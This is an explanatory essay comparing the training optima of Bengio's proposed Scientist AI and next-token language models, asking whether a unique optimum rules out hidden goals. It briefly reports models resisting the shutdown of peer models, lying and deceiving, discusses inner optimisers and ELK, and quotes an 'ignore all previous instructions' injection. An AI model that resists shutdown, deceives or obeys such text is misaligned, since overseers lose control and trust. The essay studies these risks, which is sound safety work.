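# Does the argument from a unique optimum also clear next-token predictors of hidden goals?

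## The argument from a unique optimum and the question it raises

In AI safety research, a hidden goal is an aim that a system's behaviour serves although nobody gave it that aim, such as staying in operation or pleasing users at the expense of the truth. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a design, the Scientist AI, that they expect to be free of hidden goals. It would estimate how probable statements about the world are, and its developers would never train it to act or to imitate people. Part of the case for it is mathematical. Its training objective has exactly one best solution, and a system that reached it would have no latitude to steer the world one way or another. But the objective in the first stage of training an ordinary language model also has exactly one best solution, and the text that determines that solution is full of people who pursue goals,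 deceive and persuade. The same reasoning therefore seems to clear language models of hidden goals, although Bengio regards these models as a source of danger.

### Loss, optimum and next-token pretraining

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. To train it, engineers choose a training loss, a number that measures how badly the network's answers fit the data, and run a program that gradually adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The optimum is the set of answers with the lowest possible loss, not a particular setting of the parameters, because two networks that work quite differently inside can give identical answers and so have the same loss.

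Language models begin with next-token pretraining. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The network receives a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 if the network gave the right token a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 if it gave 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01, so confident errors produce a large loss. If "yes" follows a certain passage in seven cases out of ten and "no" in the other three, the network gets the lowest average loss by giving them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The text distribution is the set of all such probabilities, for every passage and every continuation in the source of the training text, and a network that matched all of them would be at the optimum.

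A next-token predictor outputs only probabilities for the next token. To generate text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. A base model is a next-token predictor before any further training. Companies turn base models into assistants and agents largely through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they score well with raters or on tasks. This selects outputs for their results, which an argument against hidden goals has to rule out, so the base model is the fair comparison for the Scientist AI.

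### The Scientist AI in outline

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide the Scientist AI into a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories, which describe causes and effects that could explain the data. Each theory starts with a prior, its probability before any data come in. In this design, the prior halves with each extra bit needed to write the theory down. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the data if the theory holds, and rescales the products to add up to one, which gives the posterior. A theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with a prior 1,024 times smaller, so it overtakes the rival only when the data are more than 1,024 times as probable under it.

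The inference machine takes a question and a proposed answer and returns the answer's probability, averaged over the theories by their posterior weights. This averaged probability is also called a posterior. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and an action is deadly under one and harmless under the other. The averaged probability that the action is deadly is one half, whereas ordinary training could produce a model that fits only one of the theories and gives a nearly certain answer. Computing the exact average is infeasible for most questions. For example, finding the probability of rain given wet grass would require summing over sprinklers, snow, sleet and every other unstated circumstance. A neural network therefore has to approximate the answers, and its developers would train it partly on examples that the world model generates.

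LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the idea, gives an example in which the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the output is a probability, 0.05. A next-token predictor given the same sentence would output probabilities for the words that might follow it. The Scientist AI is still a proposal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for a training procedure, including that the data be labelled with who claimed what, but does not supply a finished procedure.

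### Why a single optimum would leave a goal no room

The argument from a unique optimum runs through several passages of the 2025 paper. Put together, it has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A hidden goal can act through a predictor's answers only where training leaves a choice between answers that score equally well, because only then can one of them prevail for its effects on the world.
2. The Scientist AI's training objective has a single optimum, in which every consistent question has one answer, the posterior.
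3. At the optimum, therefore, no answer can be there for the sake of its effects.

Self-fulfilling forecasts help explain the first premise. Suppose depositors trust a predictor, and someone asks it whether a bank will fail this week. If it answers 95 per cent, depositors start a run and the bank fails, but if it answers 2 per cent, they stay calm and the bank survives. Either answer looks accurate afterwards, so scoring for accuracy can't distinguish them, and a preference about the bank, wherever it came from, could decide between them without lowering the score. Bengio and colleagues (2025) worry that a purely predictive system could effectively choose among self-fulfilling prophecies in this way. They propose scoring the network only against a fixed body of data, so that nothing that happens after it answers affects the loss. They would also let questions stipulate that the answer has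 no influence, for instance because someone deletes it at once.

The second premise rests on a fact about Bayes' rule: only one probability distribution over theories is proportional to prior times likelihood, and averaging over it fixes the answer to each question. The exception is a question that supposes something impossible. A conditional probability is the probability that the condition and the answer both hold, divided by the probability of the condition. If the condition is impossible, both numbers are zero, and any answer satisfies the objective. The 2025 paper treats this as a real vulnerability, since a hidden process could use the arbitrary value to influence events. It proposes excluding contradictory questions and having a second copy of the system check whether releasing an answer might do harm.

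The weak point is the word "only" in the first premise. Bengio and colleagues write that several equally correct answers could let hidden processes manipulate outcomes, but the conclusion requires that hidden processes have no other way to do so. That is trivially true for a goal that works by picking among equally correct answers, but it may be false for a goal that gets into the answers by some other route. Bengio and colleagues are themselves cautious, writing that the single solution "reduces the chance of unintended agentic behavior".

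The paper also acknowledges that no real network will reach the optimum. It predicts that the approximation produced by training will improve as computing power grows, and contrasts this with experiments in which larger language models were more prone to deception. The safety case has never rested on uniqueness alone. The 2025 plan adds a network without memory between questions and a prior that penalises theories with hidden agendas. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues explicitly required a unique optimum at the posterior, but wrote a few lines later that "this alone is not enough to prevent implicit agency in practice". Implicit agency is their term for goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified. They add a ban on training signals that depend on an answer's consequences, and a theorem that bounds how often training would produce a dangerous predictor. Bengio still emphasised the single optimum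 when he explained the design in May 2026 to 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, describing an objective that is "globally minimised by the Bayesian predictor".

### The same premises applied to text

The argument does not depend on what the single optimum contains, so every step still holds if the text distribution replaces the posterior. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of language models, notes that if the class of models is rich enough, the next-token loss is lowest at the true probability of each next token. The gap is also the same, because the loss does not constrain what the model predicts after a passage that has no chance of occurring in the source. Much of the surrounding protection carries over too. Pretraining scores the network against a fixed body of text, and the effects that its words will later have on readers do not affect the score.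 At the optimum, each token's probability depends on how people write and not on what the token would bring about.

Bengio and colleagues accepted part of this in 2025. When defining agency, they write that a language model trained on the distribution of human text "is not goal-directed", and that the Scientist AI is similar in this respect. They say goals usually come from later training on instructions and human feedback, or from a program around the model that writes goals into its input.

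An earlier section of the same paper is hard to reconcile with that. It argues that people are agents, so a network that imitates people imitates agents, and should absorb self-preservation and the pursuit of power along with language and reasoning. The text a model receives evokes a persona, the kind of person who would have continued that text, and this person need not be benevolent. The model may infer that such a person would have a certain goal and produce words that serve it, even if the prompt never mentions the goal. The paper concedes that even unbiased and carefully calibrated probabilities do not prevent an AI from exhibiting deception and bias.

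Bengio has since pressed the point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, using the example of peer preservation, in which AI models go against their instructions to stop people from shutting down other models. Bengio reasoned that protecting one's own kind is very human, and that it is hard to see how it would help the AI achieve anything else. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio argues that this happens because people pursuing goals wrote the training text, so the patterns a model reproduces carry those goals.

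Peer preservation is weak evidence about base models. The models in question had gone through reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, say only that imitation could explain the behaviour. But the objection to the argument from a unique optimum does not need an experiment. If the unique optimum of next-token training contains the goals of the people who wrote the text, then a unique optimum does not guarantee a model without goals.

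### Three places where a hidden goal could sit

The two passages of the 2025 paper conflict only if "hidden goal" means the same thing in both. A goal could be in any of three places, and a unique optimum has different implications for each.

In the bank forecast, several answers score equally well, and something selects one of them for its effects. A single optimum leaves no such choice, whether that optimum is the posterior or the text distribution, except on impossible questions and passages, where the loss does not constrain the output.

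The argument from a unique optimum does not rule out goals in the target, because there the optimal answers themselves reproduce goal-directed behaviour. Given the opening lines of a swindler's letter to a lonely pensioner, a perfect next-token predictor gives high probability to the flattery, then to the invented emergency, then to the request for money, because such letters continue that way. This involves no choice among equally good answers, since the one correct distribution includes the swindle. If a program draws tokens from that distribution and posts the result, the letter serves the swindler's purpose even though no swindler exists, and better training only makes it more convincing. The swindler is a simulated agent, meaning a character whose words or choices a predictor reproduces.

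The definition of the posterior does not rule out this worry. Bengio and colleagues discuss the possibility, which they trace to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that some theories might fit the data and also carry hidden directives. They reply that the extra bits needed to encode the directives would remove most of such a theory's prior probability, and that the added computation would make its predictions worse elsewhere. This may well be right, but it is a claim about what the posterior contains and does not depend on the posterior being unique.

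Last, the trained network itself could have goals. The loss depends only on the network's answers, not on the computation behind them, so a network could match the optimum on nearly every training question and depart from it on the few where doing so served some goal. Such a goal could belong to what researchers call an inner optimiser, a search process that arises inside a network and has its own objective. Uniqueness implies that a network with such departures is not at the optimum. It does not establish how likely training is to produce such a network, which is why the 2026 paper needs a separate theorem. An inner goal could still affect the network's answers unless they matched the optimum exactly on every question anyone might ask.

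As Bengio and colleagues stated it in 2025, the argument addresses how much freedom a predictor has in its answers. There are three views on whether it shows more than that. The first, to which Bengio and LawZero come closest, is that it clears only the posterior, because the posterior concerns what is true, while matching the text distribution means imitating people who have goals. The second is that it clears both predictors, because a predictor can give the probability of an agent's words without having the agent's goals, which belong to the simulated agent or to whatever program uses the output. The third is that it clears neither, because training may produce a network with goals whatever the optimum is. This view also draws on an objection that a critic posted under the forum announcement of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, that several world models might fit the data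 equally well and each supply its own consistent set of answers.

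## What the unique optimum is under each objective

The text distribution and the posterior can be very different even when both are based on the same sentences, but predicting text well requires much of the inference that produces the posterior.

### The lowest possible next-token loss

Take a single passage. Let p(t) be the probability that token t follows it in the source of the text, and q(t) the probability that the network gives to t. The expected loss on this passage is −Σ p(t) log q(t), summed over all tokens. Adding and subtracting Σ p(t) log p(t) splits it into two parts:

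expected loss = −Σ p(t) log p(t) + Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)]

The first part is the entropy of the next token, which measures how unpredictable the text is and doesn't depend on the network. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the text distribution to the network's distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q(t) equals p(t) for every token.

In the earlier example of a passage that continues with "yes" in seven cases out of ten, the entropy is 0.611. A network that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has this loss. The loss is 0.693 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.765 at 0.9, so it is higher whether the probability is too low or too high.

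*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to whole texts. The expected loss on a text is the sum of the expected losses at each position. It reaches its minimum, the entropy of the text, only if the network's next-token probabilities match the source's after every passage that can occur.

This optimum concerns the average loss over everything the source could produce, while a real corpus is a finite sample in which most long passages occur once. A large enough network could get the lowest loss on the corpus by memorising what came next each time, and it could then do anything on other passages. As Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position*, the training loss alone doesn't show whether a network predicts new text well. Trained networks usually do, partly because of their inductive biases, the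 tendency of an architecture and a training method to arrive at some solutions and not others.

### The posterior as the optimum of another loss

Write D for the fixed body of data and P₀ for the prior. In the notation of Bengio and colleagues (2026), slightly simplified, the posterior probability of an answer y to a question that supposes x is

P(y | x, D) = P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D)

For theories, this means weighting each one by its prior times its likelihood, and the prior and the data fully determine those weights.

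The 2026 paper requires the training objective to be zero at the posterior and positive for every other predictor, but gives no formula that does this. Bengio and colleagues (2025) name candidates, including GFlowNets, a family of methods that train a network to generate objects with probabilities proportional to a given score. Here the score of a theory would be its prior times its likelihood. Converting these scores directly into probabilities would require a sum over all theories, which would be infeasible to compute, but training needs only the scores of the theories the network tries out. The loss is zero only when the network has the right probabilities.

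This partly answers the forum critic's objection that several world models might fit the data equally well. The posterior weights such models in proportion to their priors, and averaging their predictions still gives one answer. The objection is stronger against training because, as the 2025 paper concedes, nothing guarantees that a network will find all of these models.

The two optima also relate to data differently. The text distribution is fixed by the source, and a larger sample reveals more of it. The posterior is defined relative to the data already collected, so, as Bengio and colleagues (2026) note, a network approaches it with more computation rather than more data. The prior also lets the posterior answer questions on which the data provide little information, where the loss on a finite corpus would not determine an answer. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because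 no preference about outcomes enters into it, but they accept that a bad prior or too little data would make it mistaken.

### Conditions with probability zero

Neither objective determines the answer when the condition is impossible. The next-token loss weights the divergence for each passage by how often the passage occurs, so a passage that never occurs doesn't affect the loss. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) uses a definition in which strings of probability zero contribute nothing.

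Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The prompt "abaa" is impossible in this source, because an a never follows a b. Given impossible prompts, the network still made the numbers of a's and b's match in 43.7 per cent of cases. The researchers then trained two more networks, adding a signal that encouraged matching in one and discouraged it in the other. All three networks reached the same minimal test loss, but they differed widely in how often they matched the letters on impossible prompts. Somebody could therefore train a network to behave in a particular way on such prompts without affecting its test loss.

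The posterior is defined only when its denominator, P₀(x and D), is positive. This excludes questions that contradict themselves and also coherent questions that contradict the data. Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn that this could undermine one of their safeguards, which is to ask questions that stipulate that the predictor's answer has no influence on the world. The 2026 requirement of a single minimum can be met only if the set of questions leaves out all these cases.

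In practice, conditions that are merely very improbable may matter more. Suppose a passage occurs once in a billion and has only one possible continuation. A network that gives this continuation a probability of 0.01 adds less than five billionths to its average loss. The exact optimum is still unique, but a network can have almost the same loss and behave differently on rare passages. Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of this for in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. For a certain class of sources that have this ability, they construct distributions that lack it but are arbitrarily close in KL divergence.

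The Scientist AI has a similar weakness. The 2026 paper assumes that the trained network converges to the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the questions users ask. It acknowledges that some rare questions may still get overconfident answers after any finite amount of training.

### One hundred sentences about a drug

A small example shows how much the two optima can differ. Suppose people write sentences saying that a drug either works or fails. Forty per cent of the writers are candid and usually report the truth, and 60 per cent are promoters who nearly always write that the drug works. The table gives the probability that a sentence contains "works".

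| | Candid authors (40%) | Promoters (60%) | All authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug works | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| The drug fails | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

Even if the drug fails, 61 per cent of the sentences say it works. A next-token predictor at its optimum reproduces this figure, because any other figure would raise its loss. Promoters account for 57 of the 61 percentage points, so if a program sampled sentences from this distribution, most of the favourable ones would be promotion.

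Now suppose that a Bayesian reader knows these rates, starts with even odds on whether the drug works, and reads one hundred sentences by different authors, of which 61 say "works". Each "works" multiplies the odds that the drug works by 0.93/0.61, or about 1.5. Each "fails" multiplies them by 0.07/0.39, or about 0.18. The odds after all the sentences are

(0.93/0.61)⁶¹ × (0.07/0.39)³⁹ ≈ 10⁻¹⁸

Most of the hundred sentences state that the drug works, but about 93 would have done so if it did, so the right probability that it works is only 10⁻¹⁸. There is still a 61 per cent chance that the next sentence will state that it works, and that is the right forecast for a next-token predictor to make.

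### How text prediction uses beliefs about truth and authors

A text predictor usually can't know in advance whether the drug works, so it has to make much the same inference. If the drug is equally likely to work or fail, the first sentence says "works" with a probability of 0.77, halfway between 0.93 and 0.61. The best forecast for the second sentence then rises to 0.80 if the first says "works" and drops to 0.66 if it says "fails". After the hundred sentences above, the best forecast differs from 0.61 by less than one part in 10¹⁸. An optimal text predictor would therefore still put 61 per cent on "works" while behaving as if it were certain that the drug fails.

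One way to build such a predictor is to include a latent truth, which means treating whether the claim is true as an unobserved variable. The probability of a text is then a sum over both possibilities:

P(text) = ½ P(text | the drug works) + ½ P(text | the drug fails)

A plain text model has no latent truth variable and only multiplies the probabilities of successive sentences. But if its forecasts are the ones just given, it assigns every text the same probability as the model with latent truths. For two sentences that both say "works", the latent model's sum is ½ (0.93² + 0.61²) = 0.6185, and the plain model's product is 0.77 × 0.8032, which is also 0.6185. The two models therefore have the same loss, so adding latent truths doesn't by itself change the optimum of text prediction.

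The same holds for beliefs about authors. Suppose the predictor can infer that the drug fails and that one person wrote two sentences about it. If the author writes "works" in the first sentence, the probability that the author is a promoter rises from 0.60 to 0.93, and the probability of "works" in the second rises from 0.61 to 0.89. If the author writes "fails" in the first, the probability of "works" in the second falls to 0.17. A predictor that ignored the author would assign 0.61 in both cases and have a higher loss.

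Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, modelled each document as the product of a hidden concept, such as the usual layout of a short biography. The best prediction of the next token is then an average of the predictions under each concept, weighted by how probable that concept is given the text so far. This would explain why the language model GPT-3, when prompted with the statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, continued "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Their proof assumes that the network fits the text distribution exactly and that prompts have positive probability.

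In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for such beliefs in small transformers trained on sequences from artificial sources with known hidden states. They found that a linear map could recover the probabilities an ideal observer would give to each state from the networks' internal activity. For one source, different beliefs about the hidden state often led to the same prediction for the next token. The network still represented these beliefs differently, presumably because the differences mattered for later tokens. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large language models.

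The most precise comparison so far comes from Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*. They compare trained networks with an ideal predictor that knows the family of possible sources and the prior over them, but not which source produced the sequence. They point out that this Bayesian predictor uniquely minimises the next-token loss. In one test, which has the same form as the drug example, they trained one network on coins that came up heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time and another on coins with any bias, then tested both on coins of the first kind. Over 256 tosses, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's; the theoretical difference was 2.290 bits. Sources with more deeply hidden structure were harder. On one such source, two-layer networks had more than three times the ideal predictor's excess loss, but eight-layer networks with more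 training nearly matched it.

The text distribution can itself be a Bayesian prediction in which the unknown is the source of the text, so using Bayes' rule doesn't distinguish the Scientist AI from a next-token predictor.

These experiments mostly concern abstract hidden states, but *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) studies truth directly. It starts from the observation that false statements cluster. In a corpus of news articles, annotators marked about 2 per cent of the reported events as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A predictor that recognises one false claim can therefore predict the next one better. In the paper's simplified model, each text makes two claims, which are either both correct or both random. When the two kinds of text are equally common,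 knowing which kind a text is reduces the loss on the second claim by up to one bit. Small transformers trained on such texts first memorised the facts and only much later developed an internal signal that separated true texts from false ones.

The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B, a language model trained on ordinary text. The model's probability for the correct answer was 4.55 times lower when two false sentences preceded a factual statement than when two true ones did. The test covered only one type of fact in one model, and in the simplified setting "true" only means what the training text says most often. But the effect is in the direction the drug example predicts. A belief about truth improves text prediction partly by making further falsehoods more probable after a false statement.

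### A unique answer can rest on a misreading

The posterior of 10⁻¹⁸ depends on knowing about the promoters. If the reader wrongly assumes that every author is candid, each "works" multiplies the odds that the drug works by nine, and each "fails" divides them by nine. With 61 "works" and 39 "fails", the odds are 9²², or about 10²¹ to one, so the same hundred sentences leave the reader nearly certain of the opposite conclusion. Both posteriors are exact, and each is the unique optimum of an objective built on its own prior.

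The text contains evidence of this mistake, because if all authors were candid, about 90 or about 10 of the hundred sentences should say "works", and 61 is far from both. The correct account makes the sentences more than a trillion times as probable, so it would end up overwhelmingly favoured even if its prior probability were only one in a million. That is a reason for the very broad prior in the Scientist AI's design. A broad prior doesn't help against a theory with the labels exchanged, in which 61 per cent of sentences say "works" about drugs that work and 93 per cent about drugs that fail. This theory fits the text equally well and concludes that the drug works, so something other than fit to the text has to determine what the latent truth means.

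Feder and Urbanke measured what happens when a prior excludes the truth. They trained networks on sequences in which each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of hidden values under a fixed code, then tested them with the code scrambled. The ideal Bayesian predictor's prior contains only the old code, so it can't learn the new one from a sequence of any length. In one version of the test, its loss after 1,024 symbols was still 2.299 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor that knew the source, and the trained network's was 2.309 bits higher.

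Text prediction does not protect against consistent errors either. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained networks on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A network that reproduced these frequencies would assign half the probability to the correct solution and half to all possible wrong ones combined. When the errors were random, a network with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0 per cent to the correct solution, while smaller networks showed no preference for it. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the correct solution's share was 48.8 per cent, which fell short of half because of the length of the solutions.

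The optimum in both conditions was 50 per cent, so the preference for correct solutions was a departure from the optimum. In a further experiment with a different false rule, the correct solution got more than half, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference. The safest reading is that the text loss itself doesn't favour truth, but networks may favour it anyway when the errors have no pattern.

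### What each predictor can be asked

If both predictors can use the same beliefs about drugs and authors, they differ only in which variables they can be asked about. A next-token predictor's belief that the drug fails may be implicit in its forecasts, but none of its outputs gives that belief directly. If someone types "Does the drug work?", the predictor gives the probabilities of the words that would follow that question in the source, where some of the answers are written by promoters.

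The Scientist AI's data would mark most sentences as communication acts, which record that a certain source stated something but not whether it is true. The truth of the claim would be a separate variable with its own wording, and users could ask for its probability. Bengio and colleagues (2026) require that whenever a question involves a recorded claim, the truth of that claim is among the latent variables the system uses to explain it. They require this because training only on observed statements, with no latent variables, would never directly train the network's estimates of what is true. In the drug example, the system could then give the 10⁻¹⁸ as an answer instead of using it only as an intermediate quantity.

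But one can also ask the Scientist AI about the text. The 2026 paper argues that its design keeps all of a language model's predictive range, because one can always ask for the probability that a given text continues with a given token. An ideal Scientist AI would give a 61 per cent probability that the next sentence about a drug known to fail will say "works", the same as an ideal next-token predictor. The posterior therefore also contains the promoters' sentences, as answers to questions about what people write.

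## The view that the difference lies in what is predicted

An ideal Scientist AI and an ideal next-token predictor would agree about what people are going to write. On the view closest to Bengio's, this agreement is harmless because people would ask the Scientist AI about the world, such as whether a drug works, rather than about what someone would write. On this view, a unique optimum is valuable only if it gives the answers people want.

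### Calibrated probabilities of dishonest text

A predictor is calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the events to which it gives a 70 per cent probability happen. Bengio and colleagues (2025) use the prompt "only make true statements" to explain why a calibrated predictor is not necessarily honest. People given this instruction sometimes lie or make mistakes, so in human text it is sometimes followed by false statements. If this happens in one case out of twenty, a perfectly calibrated next-token predictor gives the false continuations a combined probability of 5 per cent, and about fifty of a thousand sampled answers will be false. More training does not reduce this number. The false answers are also not a random selection of errors, because people lie about things they have reasons to lie about.

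The two predictors also assign probabilities to different things. A next-token predictor assigns them to wordings. "The drug fails", "the drug does not work" and "the drug has no effect" have to share the probability, so each may get only a few per cent even when the failure is certain. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a statement is true, which should be the same for all three.

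So neither uniqueness nor calibration separates the two predictors. The case for the Scientist AI also needs the premise that training makes it answer "Does the drug work?" by estimating whether the drug works, rather than what somebody would reply. Bengio's group relies on the design's data labelling and its rule about latent truths for this.

### How contextualization rewrites a sentence

Contextualization starts by turning strings into statements that can be true or false. For example, "Hello!" is neither, so it becomes "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" "Red is the best color" looks like a claim but expresses a preference, so it is rewritten the same way. The pipeline then puts directly measured values, outputs of programs that somebody has run, and proven theorems into factual syntax. It presents everything else as a communication act, with its source, venue and date attached.

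The 2026 paper's worked example is a claim from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. A next-token predictor would train on the claim as written and learn to continue similar pages with similar claims. The contextualized data instead records that the society's FAQ included this claim in 2025, which is true whether or not the Earth accelerates upward.

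Moral claims are treated the same way. Philosophers disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true or false, but they can all accept that a particular person said it. Bengio and colleagues (2026) limit their accuracy argument to claims that have a definite truth value, and they do not guarantee that the system would converge on moral truth.

The boundary between the two forms is less clear than the definition suggests. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, but scientists inferred this from many studies rather than measuring it, computing it or proving it. Elsewhere the 2026 paper treats published scientific theories as communication acts, so that the system need not accept the current consensus. Whoever builds the pipeline would have to decide which rule applies. Putting a false statement in factual syntax is the more serious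 mistake. Bayes' rule treats the data as certain, so the statement would have a posterior probability of one, and no other record could lower it. Storing a true statement as a mere claim does much less harm, because other evidence can still support it. This is a good reason to make communication acts the default, as the group does.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said he expected a small percentage of errors to make little difference. He also suggested that scientific observations might need their own syntax, since instruments are noisy and experimenters occasionally cheat. A record that an instrument showed a certain value can be true even if the value is wrong. But the group has only stated requirements for contextualization and has not published an algorithm for it. The host suggested that existing language models could label who said what for an early version, and Bengio agreed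 with the general plan. Such labels would inherit some of the judgements of models trained on unlabelled text.

### The claim as one of its own explanations

Labelling alone would produce a long list of who said what. To assess whether the claims are true, the design adds a trained component, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might account for a record. The predictor assigns each statement a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities according to how well the explanation fits. Requirement 4.6 of the 2026 paper is that a recorded claim must be among its own possible explanations. For the Flat Earth record, one of the proposed statements must therefore be that the Earth accelerates upward. Others might be that the society's members distrust official science, or that the FAQ copies an older pamphlet.

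Without the rule, the system could explain the FAQ entirely by the society's traditions. The rule matters most in history, psychology and politics, where nearly all the data are communication acts and the system would otherwise get almost no practice with the factual form of a question. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the rule forces the network to commit to the probability of the claim, not to its truth.

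A claim can be on the list of explanations for the record and still get almost no support from it. Suppose the society would publish its claim with a probability of 0.9 if the Earth accelerated upward and 0.8 if it did not. The record then multiplies the odds that the Earth accelerates upward by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so odds of one in a million remain about one in a million.

Now suppose a thousand websites copy the FAQ. A reader who treated them as independent witnesses would multiply the odds by 1.125 a thousand times, or by about 10⁵¹ in total, and become certain that the Earth accelerates upward. If the explanation includes the copying, the thousand pages add no evidence beyond the original, because the sites would have copied it whether or not it was true. Bengio made the same point in the interview when he said that many people may repeat that the Earth is flat, and the better explanation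 is that they form a group with a shared false belief.

Everyday experience of falling objects does not count against the society, because an upward acceleration would reproduce the fall of a dropped stone. But gravity is about half a per cent stronger at the poles than at the equator, and this decides the matter, because a flat disc accelerating as one piece would not produce the difference. A system that has to give x a single probability must take account of such measurements as well as the FAQ.

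### Goals as evidence to explain

The same treatment applies to sentences that people write to achieve a goal. Lu and Bengio give the example of a company that states on a certain date that its product is safe. The record is evidence that the company made the statement. Whether the product is safe is one latent variable, and whether the company wants to protect its sales can be another.

An optimal next-token predictor continues the swindler's letter to a pensioner in a way that serves the swindle. The Scientist AI would instead have a record that an unknown sender asked for money for an operation. It could assign probabilities to the explanations that the sender needs an operation and that the sender is lying to get the money, which makes the swindler's goal part of a claim it assesses. Similarly, LawZero expects that if a text told the system to ignore all previous instructions, the system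 would record only that somebody wrote those words, rather than obey them. Bengio and colleagues (2026) hope for the same partial protection against poisoned data, although they note that an attack on the contextualization pipeline itself could get around it.

This is the strongest part of the case. A next-token predictor at its optimum may distinguish what the swindler says from what the swindler wants, but it outputs only the swindler's words or someone else's. The Scientist AI represents the swindler's intention separately, and users can ask about it.

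LawZero goes further and writes that the predictor "never learns to imitate" the deceptive and self-preserving patterns in human writing. But most of the observed records are still things that people said, and training still rewards the system for assigning them accurate probabilities. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the procedure is in a way closer to pretraining than to reinforcement learning. The network must therefore learn how liars write to explain their letters, and a user can ask it how a letter would continue. Contextualization makes other kinds of answer available besides imitation.

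### What text leaves open about meaning

All this depends on the variable named "the Earth accelerates upward" being about the Earth. The name doesn't guarantee that, because inside the system a name is a string whose meaning depends on how training connects it to everything else.

In the drug example, a theory with the labels exchanged fitted the text equally well and reversed the conclusion, so no amount of text would have exposed it. Logic can expose an exchange of true and false that covers every statement. Suppose A is true and B is false, so "A and B" is false. After the exchange, A is false, B is true, and "A and B" is true. A system that has to respect the ordinary meaning of "and" can't assign these values. The word "not" doesn't reveal the exchange, because A and its negation have opposite values both before and after it. An exchange limited to a few statements with few logical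 ties to the rest could also go unnoticed.

A more worrying misreading is logically consistent. The variable could stand for what a certain kind of author asserts, or for what a careful, well-informed human would conclude. Careful humans respect the meaning of "and" and are right about most things. When they are wrong, they write what they believe rather than what is true. The world influences text only through what people think about it. A variable that tracks expert opinion can therefore predict text at least as well as one that tracks the truth, and better on questions where the experts are wrong.

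Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit that does theoretical work. They imagine a vault that holds a diamond. An AI model predicts what the vault's cameras will show after various actions, and does this so well that its internal state includes the diamond's location. In some scenarios, a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. A human looking at the screen would still see a diamond and conclude that it was safe, although the model's internal state reflects the theft.

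The owners want a second component, the reporter, to read the model's internal state and answer questions in plain language. They train it on scenarios in which humans know the right answer. One reporter that does well in training is the direct translator, which finds the part of the internal state that represents the diamond and reports it. Another is the human simulator, which predicts what a human would conclude from the camera images and reports that instead. Both give the same answers on every training scenario, so they have the same training loss. Their answers differ only when something fools the humans, which is when an honest answer matters most.

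Bengio and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem and conclude that a system should predict whether X is true, not whether someone would say X. Bengio also argues that the latent variables in the vault case are anonymous, so nobody knows where in the network to look for the diamond, while those in the Scientist AI are English sentences that users can ask about by name. This solves the problem of finding a variable to ask about, but it leaves open whether the sentence "the diamond is in the vault" stands for the diamond or for what people would conclude about it. Bengio and colleagues (2026) accept that linguistic competence alone does not guarantee the intended meaning.

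A prior under which the names refer to expert opinion also leads to exactly one posterior, so the fact that the posterior is unique does not settle the question either.

### What might fix the meaning

The main reply is about compression. A single fact, such as a compound having a certain property, can explain laboratory reports, patents, warnings, translations and complaints by people who never met. A theory without the fact has to account for each of them separately, which takes more bits and so lowers its prior probability. The same words also name both the claim in the record and the latent variable, so the most compact way to learn both is to give them a shared meaning. Finally, facts constrain one another, whereas two people can contradict each other and the records of what they said can both be true. Bengio and colleagues (2026) derive their Assumption 4.10 from these points, that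 with enough data the theories which dominate the posterior will typically give factual variables a central role.

This is convincing where witnesses are independent. If observers in unconnected places report the same eclipse, an eclipse explains their reports much more briefly than a coincidence of opinions does. It is weaker where errors have a common source. If a generation of doctors learned a false doctrine from one textbook, "the textbook taught it" explains their writings as compactly as any fact would, and more accurately. Krestnikov's experiments with mathematical problems showed this on a small scale, as networks no longer favoured correct solutions when the errors followed one consistent rule.

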